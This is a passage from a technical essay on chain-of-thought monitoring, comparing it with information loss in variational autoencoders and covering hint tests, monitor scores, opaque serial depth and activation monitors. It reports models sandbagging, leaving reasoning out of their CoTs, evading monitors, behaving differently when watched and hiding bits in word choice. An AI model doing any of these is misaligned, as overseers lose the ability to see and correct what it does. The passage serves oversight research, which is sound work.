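| Mean always 0, σ of 0.5 for half the data and 2 for the rest | 0.81 bits | no | 0.37 bits |
| Mean with variance 0.75, σ always 0.5 | 1 bit | yes | 1 bit |

Judging by the KL divergence alone, the dimension in the top row looks useful. The active-units rule correctly excludes it, but it counts the second dimension, which is nearly all noise, and misses the third, whose spread carries some information about the data. Such errors seem to be rare in trained models, since the rule almost always agreed with the one Clapham and colleagues proposed.

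Researchers can also estimate the last column directly. They draw a value *z* from the encoder's output for some *x* and compute

log [*q*(*z*|*x*) / *q̂*(*z*)]

where *q̂*(*z*) is the encoder's density at *z* averaged over *N* pieces of data, including *x*. The average over many draws estimates the mutual information. Because *x* alone contributes *q*(*z*|*x*)/*N* to *q̂*(*z*), the ratio can never exceed *N*, and the estimate can't exceed log *N*. With a batch of 100 texts, the ceiling is 6.6 bits, however much the code carries.

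For the 60,000 images that Hoffman and Johnson used, the ceiling is 11.0 nats. Their larger model reached 10.67, so its code almost identified the individual image. But a code could reach the same figure by giving every image an arbitrary number, which would tell a reader nothing about what the image shows.

A more specific test is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as the topic of a text, from *z*. If the probe succeeds, *z* contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to find it. A monitor that reads a CoT for signs of cheating is in effect a probe and has the same limits.

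### Hints

The best-known test of whether a CoT reveals what influenced an answer uses hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer because of the hint, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its CoT. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

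In a hint test, the tester changes something in the input and checks whether the channel changes with it. This is roughly like counting active units.

Korbak's objection to tests on easy tasks applies strongly here, because a model needs hardly any reasoning to copy a letter from the prompt. In his talk, he cites research by Google DeepMind and by METR, an independent evaluator, that suggests CoTs become more faithful as tasks get harder. METR's August 2025 study used hints that took substantial work to exploit, and the CoTs almost always revealed that the model was using them. Bürger and colleagues describe the Google DeepMind study's monitoring results as perfect or nearly perfect.

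The difficulty that matters here is how much reasoning the model needs to use the hint, not how hard the question is. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions, which doesn't contradict METR. A difficult physics question gives the model more reason to use the hint, but the model still only has to copy a letter. Bürger and colleagues make the same distinction, and think the Google DeepMind tasks very probably required a long stretch of reasoning about what the monitor was looking for.

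A model might also have chosen the hinted answer anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that testers can't generally identify which individual answers the hint caused. They can only work out a minimum share:

R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

where *p*₁ is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and *p*₀ is the rate without it. Suppose a model answers A in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. Then R is 0.6, so the hint was responsible for at least 30 of the 50 answers. If the CoT acknowledges the hint in 15 of the 50, the model gets a score of 15/30, or 0.5.

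This score is lenient. The hint may also have influenced some of the other 20 answers, and a model that acknowledged it in the wrong 30 runs would still get full marks. Even so, Bürger and colleagues found that the score was close to zero for the patient's sex and the thyroxine note. It was also well below 1 for sex and age in a second diagnosis task with 48 possible conditions.

The score also doesn't measure false alarms, because the study has no reliable cases for doing so. Removing a fact from the prompt can show that it influenced some answers, but it rarely proves that it had no influence on the rest. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could therefore get a perfect score by calling every fact influential.

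### Scoring both kinds of error

OpenAI's 24 test environments fall into three groups. Intervention evaluations work like hint tests. In process evaluations, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that a proof could use, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that testers can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The last two groups resemble probes on *z*, with a language model as the classifier.

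The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* defines as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it passes runs that don't. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and passes 95% of honest ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If 1% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that flags runs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is no better than guessing.

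The score does not reflect how common the property is, though this strongly affects how many of the monitor's flags are correct. Suppose one run in a thousand involves cheating and the monitor with a score of 0.855 reads 100,000 runs. It catches 90 of the 100 cheats and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If it instead caught 95% of cheats and correctly cleared 90% of the other runs, its score would be the same, but it would catch 95 cheats and raise 9,990 false alarms. A developer who plans to have people check every flag needs to know both rates.

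A good score sets a lower limit on the mutual information. If half the runs involve cheating, the same monitor's verdicts carry about 0.62 bits of information about whether a given run involves cheating. A reader can't extract more information than the text contains, so if the monitor saw only the CoT, the CoT must carry at least 0.62 bits. There is no corresponding upper limit from a bad score, because a better monitor might extract information that this one missed.

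*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures prediction rather than faithfulness. If a model does a long multiplication and leaves out the fact that 2 × 2 = 4, its CoT is an incomplete record of its computation, but any monitor that knows the fact can still follow it. A test that required complete faithfulness would fail many CoTs that are good enough for oversight.

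The same shared knowledge can, however, make a CoT look more informative than it is. If a task is nearly impossible, a monitor with that knowledge might guess that the model cheated, regardless of the CoT. To measure what the CoT adds, a tester has to compare the monitor's scores with and without it, with everything else unchanged. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with monitors that are given only actions and final outputs.

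### A decline that was only noise

Intervention evaluations can also mislead when the intervention stops working. OpenAI's suite includes a test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly. The score on this test appeared to drop late in one large reinforcement learning run, and an overseer could easily have concluded that training had taught the model to hide its sandbagging.

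Guan and colleagues traced the drop to chance. For each problem, they sampled the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept the problems on which the intervention seemed to increase wrong answers. Suppose the true rate of wrong answers is 30% in both conditions. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and on nearly half of such problems the measured rate will be higher with the intervention by chance. The monitor's score then falls because it fails to detect sandbagging that never happened. Guan and colleagues also read samples from the later steps and found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the intervention suggested.

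To correct this, OpenAI uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same samples for both would have selected problems where the effect looked large by chance, so it would still have been overstated. With the new method, too few problems passed from about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score, apparently because the model had stopped sandbagging in response to the intervention.

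### Length, size and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2025 results provide some evidence on whether more capable models give a monitor less information. The company pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that spanned a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at settings where they were about equally capable.

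A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the small model a monitorability tax. The comparison with VAEs would predict this result, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

Monitors also generally did better when OpenAI let a single model think for longer. But length is a poorer measure than the KL term of how much a monitor can learn from the CoT. A low KL divergence proves that there is little to learn, whereas even a short CoT can reveal a model's plan in a few tokens, such as "I'll edit the tests".

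Reinforcement learning had little effect in the two large training runs OpenAI examined. Scores rose during the early steps and then stayed about the same. OpenAI says this doesn't rule out a decline in much larger runs.

The averages obscure some weak results. Scores were very low in Scruples, an environment that tests whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. An overseer worried mainly about flattery would learn little from a good average over the other environments.

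Scores depend on the monitor as well as the model. Larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer usually did better. When OpenAI varied how long a monitor could think about the behaviour of its o4-mini model, the extra thinking helped more if the monitor could see the CoT. This fits the idea of usable information, which is defined relative to the reader. It also means that scores from different years can't be compared directly unless the monitor stays the same.

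OpenAI also asked a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the CoT that the model wrote before replying. This improved the scores, particularly when the original CoT was short. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less. So a model can sometimes provide information that its original CoT left out, although the model writes its follow-up after the fact, and it might be a plausible reconstruction.

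### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's shorter CoTs lowered its scores even when OpenAI did not tell the model to hide anything. The scores mostly recovered at longer lengths but stayed lower in a few settings. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than before.

The recovery at longer lengths is good evidence that Astra's writing had not become generally unreadable. It is less reassuring for an overseer, who has to work with the CoTs that Astra actually writes. The comparison may also overstate how well Astra can be monitored, because a model that usually writes little probably writes more on the problems it finds hard, where it most needs its CoT.

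When a CoT monitor gets worse, better monitoring of actions partly makes up for the loss, but it also reduces what the CoT adds. In an invented example, the CoT monitor's score falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while the action monitor's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The advantage of reading the CoT shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10, although overseers still do better with it.

*Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that Astra learned something from descriptions of AI companies monitoring CoTs, since pretraining data may now include many of them. OpenAI's explanation doesn't address this possibility. The evaluation scores can't be used to confirm it or rule it out, because they measure how much a monitor could detect, not why the model wrote less.

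OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary or seemingly unrelated text. This is reassuring only to the extent that its tests could have detected such hidden reasoning, as with a probe of a VAE's latent variable that finds nothing. An estimate of mutual information would be better evidence because it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how the reasoning is encoded. But nobody can average over all the CoTs a model might write the way researchers average over a latent variable with a few dozen dimensions.

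### Cases in which readers do no better than chance

Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote in response to Astra's results that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a testbed from 2026, measures how well some possible substitutes work. In each of its nine tasks, the CoT leaves out or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Both human reviewers and leading language models with carefully optimised prompts frequently did no better than chance on these tasks.

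The testbed compares these readers with probes, word-frequency classifiers, and a language-model agent that has tools for examining a model's internals. No method was best overall. Narrow classifiers did best on some tasks, the agent on others, and ordinary language-model monitors on still others. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and one that doesn't, and the comparison relies on the second. Suppose most of the dishonest examples in a training set were about chemistry. A classifier could do well on similar data by detecting chemistry, but fail when the subject changed.

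When a classifier that only counts words beats a careful reader on unfamiliar data, the text must contain information that the reader missed. So poor scores for readers don't always mean the CoT is uninformative. But the testbed contains only cases chosen because they are difficult for readers, so it can't show how often a monitor would meet such cases in practice.

### What the UK's tests add

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of interest, even a harmless one. In AISI's December 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues define it more narrowly, as how well a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. A model that explains its mathematics clearly but leaves out its misbehaviour could do well under OpenAI's definition and badly under AISI's.

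UK AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. It then tracked those foundations in its pre-release tests of new models and found the weakening described earlier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) links this work to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during its own testing.

According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In tests where models tried to evade a monitor that saw only their actions, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones. This is the reverse of the trend in OpenAI's ordinary evaluations of Astra, but the two results are compatible, since a model's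 actions may be easier to interpret when it isn't trying to avoid detection and harder when it is.

Controllability isn't a reliable substitute for these monitoring tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on both and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring evaluation used. For example, a model's ability to write in lowercase on request may be a poor predictor of whether its CoT reveals a hint.

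### What a high score leaves open

Each of these tests checks for something a researcher has already thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that each of its evaluations covers a single aspect of a model's reasoning and that many properties remain untested. If a probe finds a text's topic in a latent variable, that doesn't show whether the variable also encodes the author's mood. Similarly, a monitor's success at detecting hints is only weak evidence that it can detect sabotage.

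A test of ordinary size can also miss rare failures. If a monitor catches all 300 cases of cheating in an evaluation, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, since a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. A 1% miss rate may be far too high for misbehaviour that could be catastrophic. As models become better behaved, they also produce fewer cases on which to test the monitor. OpenAI notes that harmless tasks would remain available, but that it is unclear how well they predict failures in the real world.

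凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes change their performance depending on whether they are being monitored. If a model recognises an evaluation, a high score may apply only to how it writes during evaluations.

A high score also doesn't show that the model relies on its CoT, because a model may write its plans down even when it doesn't need to.

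## Closing the paths around the channel

A downstream module can bypass a channel only if it can get the information it needs elsewhere, so developers can try to remove the other sources. VAE researchers have restricted the decoder's inputs and how it responds to *z*, and other researchers have built similar restrictions into models that people are supposed to read. These designs make the output depend on the channel, but they also create training pressure to put content into the channel that its readers can't recognise.

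### Hiding data from the decoder

Word dropout, one of the remedies that Bowman and colleagues tried, hides some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. In the two-bit example, suppose the sequential decoder can't see the first bit a fraction *d* of the time. If the model ignores *z*, its average loss is then 1 + *d* bits, because the decoder has to guess the second bit whenever the first is hidden. If it uses *z*, the loss is still 1 bit. The two losses were equal without dropout, so dropout gives the model a reason to use *z*. At *d* = 0.25, it would still use *z* if the encoder's error added a fifth of a bit.

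Real text has many local details that a latent variable can't hold, so hiding words makes predictions worse. Bowman and colleagues also tried hiding all the preceding words. On news text, the VAE's loss was then 125, of which 15 came from the KL term, while a plain language model that also couldn't see the preceding words had a loss of 135. The latent variable helped, but a plain model that could see the preceding words had a loss of only 100.

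A gentler restriction is to give the decoder only nearby words, much as the image decoders of Chen and colleagues were given only nearby pixels. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions*. They used a convolutional decoder and controlled how many previous words it could use by changing the spacing of its connections. The more previous words it could use, the less information the latent variable carried. With a well-chosen range, the VAE predicted text better than a standard recurrent language model, so this restriction need not make the model worse overall. But the designer has to find the right range by trial and error.

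### Forcing the decoder to respond

Wang and colleagues restrict the decoder's form instead of its inputs. Following their non-identifiability theorem, they design a decoder in which two different latent values cannot produce the same output distribution. They build it from gradients of convex functions. In one dimension, the slope of a strictly convex function always increases, so it never takes the same value twice. For example, the slope of *z*² is 2*z*.

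In principle, this guarantee doesn't reduce the achievable likelihood, because the restricted decoder can still model any distribution that an unrestricted one could. Wang and colleagues report less collapse on artificial and real data, with no loss of fit. But even a decoder that multiplies *z* by 0.001 meets the condition.

Kinoshita and colleagues address this by setting a minimum response. For any two latent values *z* and *z*′, their decoder *f* must satisfy

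‖*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′)‖ ≥ *L* ‖*z* − *z*′‖

where the developer chooses *L*. They prove that the true posterior must then differ from the prior by at least a certain amount, and that this amount does not shrink as *L* rises. They measure the difference by comparing the gradients of the two log-densities. The proof assumes that the encoder can match the true posterior, so it doesn't cover collapse caused by an encoder that is too restricted.

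A linear example shows the penalty the constraint imposes. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 4, and the developer also fixes the decoder's noise variance at 4, so an unconstrained linear decoder would multiply *z* by zero. The table gives the best result when the decoder must multiply *z* by at least *L*. The penalty is the average number of extra bits per data point, compared with a perfect fit.

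| Minimum response *L* | Information in *z* | Cost in likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 bits | practically none |
| 1 | 0.13 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 2 | 0.29 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 4 | 0.42 bits | 0.58 bits |

The decoder in the first row meets the condition of Wang and colleagues, but its latent variable is useless. In the last row, the latent variable carries less than half a bit of information, while the model incurs a penalty of more than half a bit for it. Here the constraint treats a symptom, since the developer could get more information into *z* with no added penalty by lowering the noise variance.

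This kind of remedy works poorly for written reasoning. Different latent values should produce different pictures, but a reasoning model should reach 408 from any correct derivation of 17 × 24. Requiring different CoTs to lead to different answers would penalise this correct behaviour. A workable rule would apply only to differences that should change the answer, such as a derivation ending in 418 instead of 408, and somebody would have to specify those differences for every task.

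### Answering from the reasoning alone

Hiding the input carries over more easily. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model that reads a question and writes a CoT, then has to answer from the CoT without seeing the question. They compare the CoT to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder. The reward for each CoT is

ln *p*(answer | CoT) − ln *p*₀(answer | CoT₀)

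where *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and CoT₀ is what that copy wrote for the same question. A KL penalty keeps the CoTs close to what the original model would write, and a cap limits them to between 50 and 150 tokens, depending on the task.

For comparison, they also trained a version in which the answering step still had access to the question. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

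| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and most of the drop was on the exam questions. The loss on GSM8K may have little to do with the missing question, because a simpler version of the training method reached 62.2% there with the question still hidden. None of the variants came close to recovering the loss on MMLU, possibly because a short CoT can't hold everything in an exam question that might matter.

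Viteri and colleagues then damaged the CoTs by deleting tokens, replacing characters or cutting off one end. On the science questions, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the one that could. On SVAMP the difference was 11 points. Some of this follows from the set-up, because one model can still read the original question while the other has only the damaged text. The result confirms that the answer depends on the CoT, but it doesn't show that training taught the model a habit of relying on the CoT that would persist if it could see the question again.

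The exception was the addition task, where damaging the CoTs hurt both versions about equally. Replacing a fifth of the characters eliminated roughly half of their correct answers. A model that can't add fifteen numbers without writing down the running totals relies on its CoT whether or not it can see the question. Closing the side path therefore matters most on tasks where the model could answer without the CoT.

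On those tasks, however, the model can still work out the answer while it reads the question and then write it into the CoT with a plausible justification. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the CoT is sufficient for the answer, not that it records how the model found it. They consider the shortcut unlikely because a hard question takes more computation than the model can do while reading. That argument is reasonable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it weakens as models get better at answering hard questions without a CoT.

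They also checked whether the CoTs were written in a private code. During training on GSM8K, the CoTs also became more useful to three other models, including GPT-2, which is much smaller and probably couldn't decode anything elaborate. This is good evidence that at least some of the useful content was in ordinary language. But a CoT that only states the answer would help GPT-2 too, so the test can't show that the CoTs contain the reasoning behind the answer.

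This method would be harder to apply to the coding agent. The agent needs the exact contents of the file to write an edit, so with the file hidden it would have to copy the relevant code into its CoT. If the developer lets it reopen the file when it writes the edit, the side path is open again.

### Named concepts and what leaks through them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a design that imposes a stricter format on the channel. A model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the label would be the severity of the arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction. A correction to a text CoT, by contrast, may have no effect on the model's answer.

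The named concepts may not contain everything the label depends on. If *c* is the true list of concepts for an input *x* with label *y*, then

missing information = *H*(*y*|*c*) − *H*(*y*|*x*)

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and the concepts follow from the input. Suppose the concepts leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about severity and the whole X-ray leaves 0.2. Training can then improve the prediction by up to 0.4 bits if it gets other information through the channel. This is leakage.

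The concept scores usually have room for extra information. A model that predicts bone spurs returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that whenever there are spurs, it returns 0.91 if the patient also has some unnamed sign of severe disease and 0.90 if not. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", so the model's accuracy on the concept is unaffected. If half of the patients with spurs have the sign, this raises their average concept loss by only 0.008 bits compared with always returning 0.91, and it gives the label predictor one extra bit about each of them. A developer who trains both parts together would need to give the concept loss a very large weight for this increase to outweigh the benefit to label prediction.

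*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious countermeasures don't fully remove it. Rounding each score to yes or no would erase the difference between 0.90 and 0.91, but it would also discard real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a blurred image. Even after rounding, a list of 30 concepts can carry up to 30 bits, so the model could encode other information by giving wrong values for a few unimportant concepts.

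Some developers prefer to add a few unnamed numbers that carry the missing information from the input to the label predictor alongside the concepts. This recovers accuracy and removes much of the incentive for leakage. But unless something prevents it, these numbers can also carry the information about bone spurs, and the label predictor may then stop using the concept score. If it does, the prediction stays the same when the doctor corrects the score. The best encoder in the linear conditional VAE puts into *z* only what the input doesn't already predict. This suggests a better division, in which the developer trains the unnamed numbers to carry only what the concepts leave out, although no reader would know what those numbers meant.

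When a task needs more than the readable content in the channel, the model can send the rest through an open side path. If that path is closed, either the model performs worse or the extra content enters the channel in a form that readers don't recognise.

This is a problem for overseers because the usual tests of reliance would show an improvement. If a tester changed the score from 0.91 to 0.90, the prediction would change, and the tester would correctly conclude that the output depends on the channel. The same is true of encoded reasoning in a CoT. After closing a side path, a developer therefore also needs to test whether the output depends on the meaning people see in the channel, for example by paraphrasing the CoT.

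The KL penalty that Viteri and colleagues use gives only partial protection. It discourages strange-looking text, which the original model would rarely write. But if the original model gives two synonyms equal probability, the trained model can hide one bit in the choice between them. This adds at most 1 bit to the KL divergence, no more than conveying one bit openly would. The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish a code hidden in ordinary wording from ordinary reasoning.

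### Limits on unwritten computation

A company can't hide a user's request from its leading model, but it can limit how much the model computes between written tokens. The model could still bypass its written reasoning, but not for tasks that require long serial reasoning.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure the limit. They break a model's computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points that people can read, usually the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 steps, because a machine can add them in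 pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit. For the largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion parameters, the limit is

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such limits in seconds from a model's code. Its results were about 28% higher than their calculations by hand, which can take hours. An outside evaluator could use it without the trained weights.

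Other designs behave very differently as the text gets longer.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | With the number of layers, and only logarithmically with the text |
| Network that carries an internal state from token to token | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Reasoning passed on as internal states instead of tokens | With the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps |
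| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | Without any limit set by the size of the model or the text |

If the 27-billion-parameter model replaced 1,000 tokens of CoT with 1,000 unreadable internal states, the upper limit would rise from about 11,700 to about 11.7 million. Recurrent depth is a smaller change, since looping the layers twice at most doubles the depth per token. But capping the number of loops may not be enough. Some looped designs save memory by letting early passes at one position read what later passes stored at previous positions. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, information can then move from later passes back to earlier ones without appearing in the text, so the longest opaque chain can grow with the length of the CoT. The tokens themselves might be filler that only gives the model more time to compute. A useful cap therefore has to apply to the longest opaque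 path through the whole response.

So far, the proposals are mostly about disclosure. Redwood Research wants companies to publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex reasoning without writing it down, or whether copies of a model could communicate in a form people can't read. It suggests that companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models. Its companion document specifies a version of the measure for these reports.

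One published definition of a text bottleneck, by the researcher Fabien Roger, does include a number: a model has a bottleneck if every path of more than 100,000 "heavy" serial operations passes through text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition ("neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in long, opaque chains of recurrence). As a regulatory limit, 100,000 would be loose. If each layer of a 100-layer model contained five heavy operations, the model would use 500 per token, and a developer could increase that 200-fold before reaching the threshold. The threshold isn't comparable with the figures for Gemma, which also count small operations.

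A cap on depth is only as reliable as the judgement that the tokens are readable. If a model's CoT is encoded, the opaque chain of computation continues through it, and the true depth is far greater than the official one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking readability with monitorability evaluations and by asking whether training encouraged text that resembles human language. They expect the argument from training to weaken if developers greatly scale up reasoning training.

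The other weakness is that depth limits the number of sequential steps, not how much a model achieves with them. Pachocki put the depth of all OpenAI's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet the measured no-CoT horizon rose more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Contamination may account for part of that rise, but a cap wouldn't stop models from learning to use the same depth better. It would preserve the necessity argument for tasks that need very long serial computation, but those might become a smaller share of the tasks that worry overseers. Fortune (2026) reports that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, so a cap would also have a commercial cost. Still, it would prevent the most drastic change in the table at a modest cost, and an evaluator could check it far more easily than a promise to keep CoTs readable.

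### Reading the side path

Overseers could also leave the side path open and try to read what passes along it, which in a reasoning model means examining the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. The company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the trend is not limited to OpenAI.

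Some of the new tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation from the model under study, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the audit's findings with independent methods.

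This system is an autoencoder with a text channel and no side path, so it is open to leakage. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies could come to use certain phrases in a private sense. A description could also include a false detail without affecting the reconstruction, if the second copy has learned to ignore it. Encouragingly, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, but accurate reconstruction alone is not evidence that a particular sentence in a description is true.

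Lindsey says the concern that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Pachocki also sees great value in combining CoT monitoring with activation monitoring, and says OpenAI is working on monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

A second monitor helps most when it catches the cases that the first one misses. Suppose a CoT monitor misses 20% of misbehaviour and an activation monitor misses 40%. If their failures are independent, only 8% escapes both. If the activation monitor misses everything that the CoT monitor misses, 20% still escapes. The failures might be closer to independent, because activations contain reasoning that a model never writes down. But developers often check an activation monitor against what the model wrote or did, and those checks are least informative about cases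 in which the model wrote nothing.

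## Rewarding the channel for carrying information

Developers can also leave the side path open and instead change the training schedule or what the objective rewards. Collapse has several causes, so a change that addresses one may not affect another.

### Lowering or delaying the penalty

The simplest change to a VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β:

objective = E_q[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

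In KL annealing, β starts near 0 and rises to 1 during training, so the encoder and decoder can develop a code before the full penalty applies. This can prevent accidental collapse early in training. But training ends on the ordinary ELBO, so annealing can't help if the ELBO favours collapse. Cyclical annealing repeats the rise several times. Long and colleagues compared it with other remedies on the Yahoo texts, using 32 latent dimensions.

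| Training method | Loss | KL term (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 328.0 | – | – | – |
| Standard VAE | 328.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclical annealing | 328.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word dropout | 330.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Extra encoder updates | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15 |
| Max pooling | 327.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9 |

Cyclical annealing made no difference here. Keeping β below 1 throughout training does change which solutions score best under the objective. In experiments by He and colleagues, a weight of 0.4 was low enough to keep information in *z*, but lower weights mostly added mismatch with the prior.

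More information in *z* doesn't always mean a better model. Word dropout and extra encoder updates led to almost the same amount of information in *z*, but the model trained with word dropout fits the texts worse than a plain language model, while the one trained with extra encoder updates fits them better.

### Changing how the encoder trains

The extra encoder updates are meant to keep the encoder from lagging behind the true posterior. He and colleagues measure the mutual information on held-out data after each pass through the training set, and return to ordinary training once it stops rising. They reason that the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior pulls both towards the prior only while at least one is still close to it. An earlier method, which refined the latent values separately for each text, also avoided collapse but was more than ten times slower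 than ordinary VAE training.

Long and colleagues propose that collapse also occurs because the encoder's internal features are too similar for different texts. A recurrent encoder normally passes on only its state after the last word, and the later words dominate that state. Max pooling instead takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. As the table shows, this did nearly as well as the extra updates, with less computation.

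Variance equalisation, the remedy that Demisse proposed in 2026, reduces the noise between encoder and decoder. The decoder receives

*z* = μ + σ^λ ε, with λ > 1

where ε is random noise, but the KL term still uses the original σ. If λ is 2, a dimension with σ = 0.9 reaches the decoder with noise of 0.81. The change also pushes every dimension towards the same value, σ = λ^(−1/(λ−1)), which is 0.5 when λ is 2. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 to 1, and on handwritten characters it fell from 13 to 0. Reconstruction improved on both.

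Fewer collapsed dimensions isn't always better, though. Demisse points out that the corner pixels of such images carry no information, so some dimensions should collapse. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the code's true divergence from the prior is also 0.86 bits per dimension larger than the value used in the objective, which can make new images generated from the prior worse.

### A minimum that the decoder can ignore

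Free bits replaces each latent dimension's KL term in the loss with max(KL, *k*), so carrying up to *k* bits of information doesn't increase the loss. In the two-bit example, a threshold of 1 bit breaks the tie. The KL term is 1 bit whether or not the sequential decoder uses *z*, so its total loss is 2 bits if it ignores *z* and 1 bit if it uses *z* exactly. In the earlier swap test on a text VAE, free bits likewise made the decoder respond more to a changed latent value.

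δ-VAE makes the minimum compulsory. The developer chooses the prior and the encoder's family of distributions so that they can never match:

KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) ≥ δ for every encoder in the family

The encoder then can't return the prior, so it can't benefit from doing so. Melis and colleagues describe this as ensuring there is always an approximation gap.

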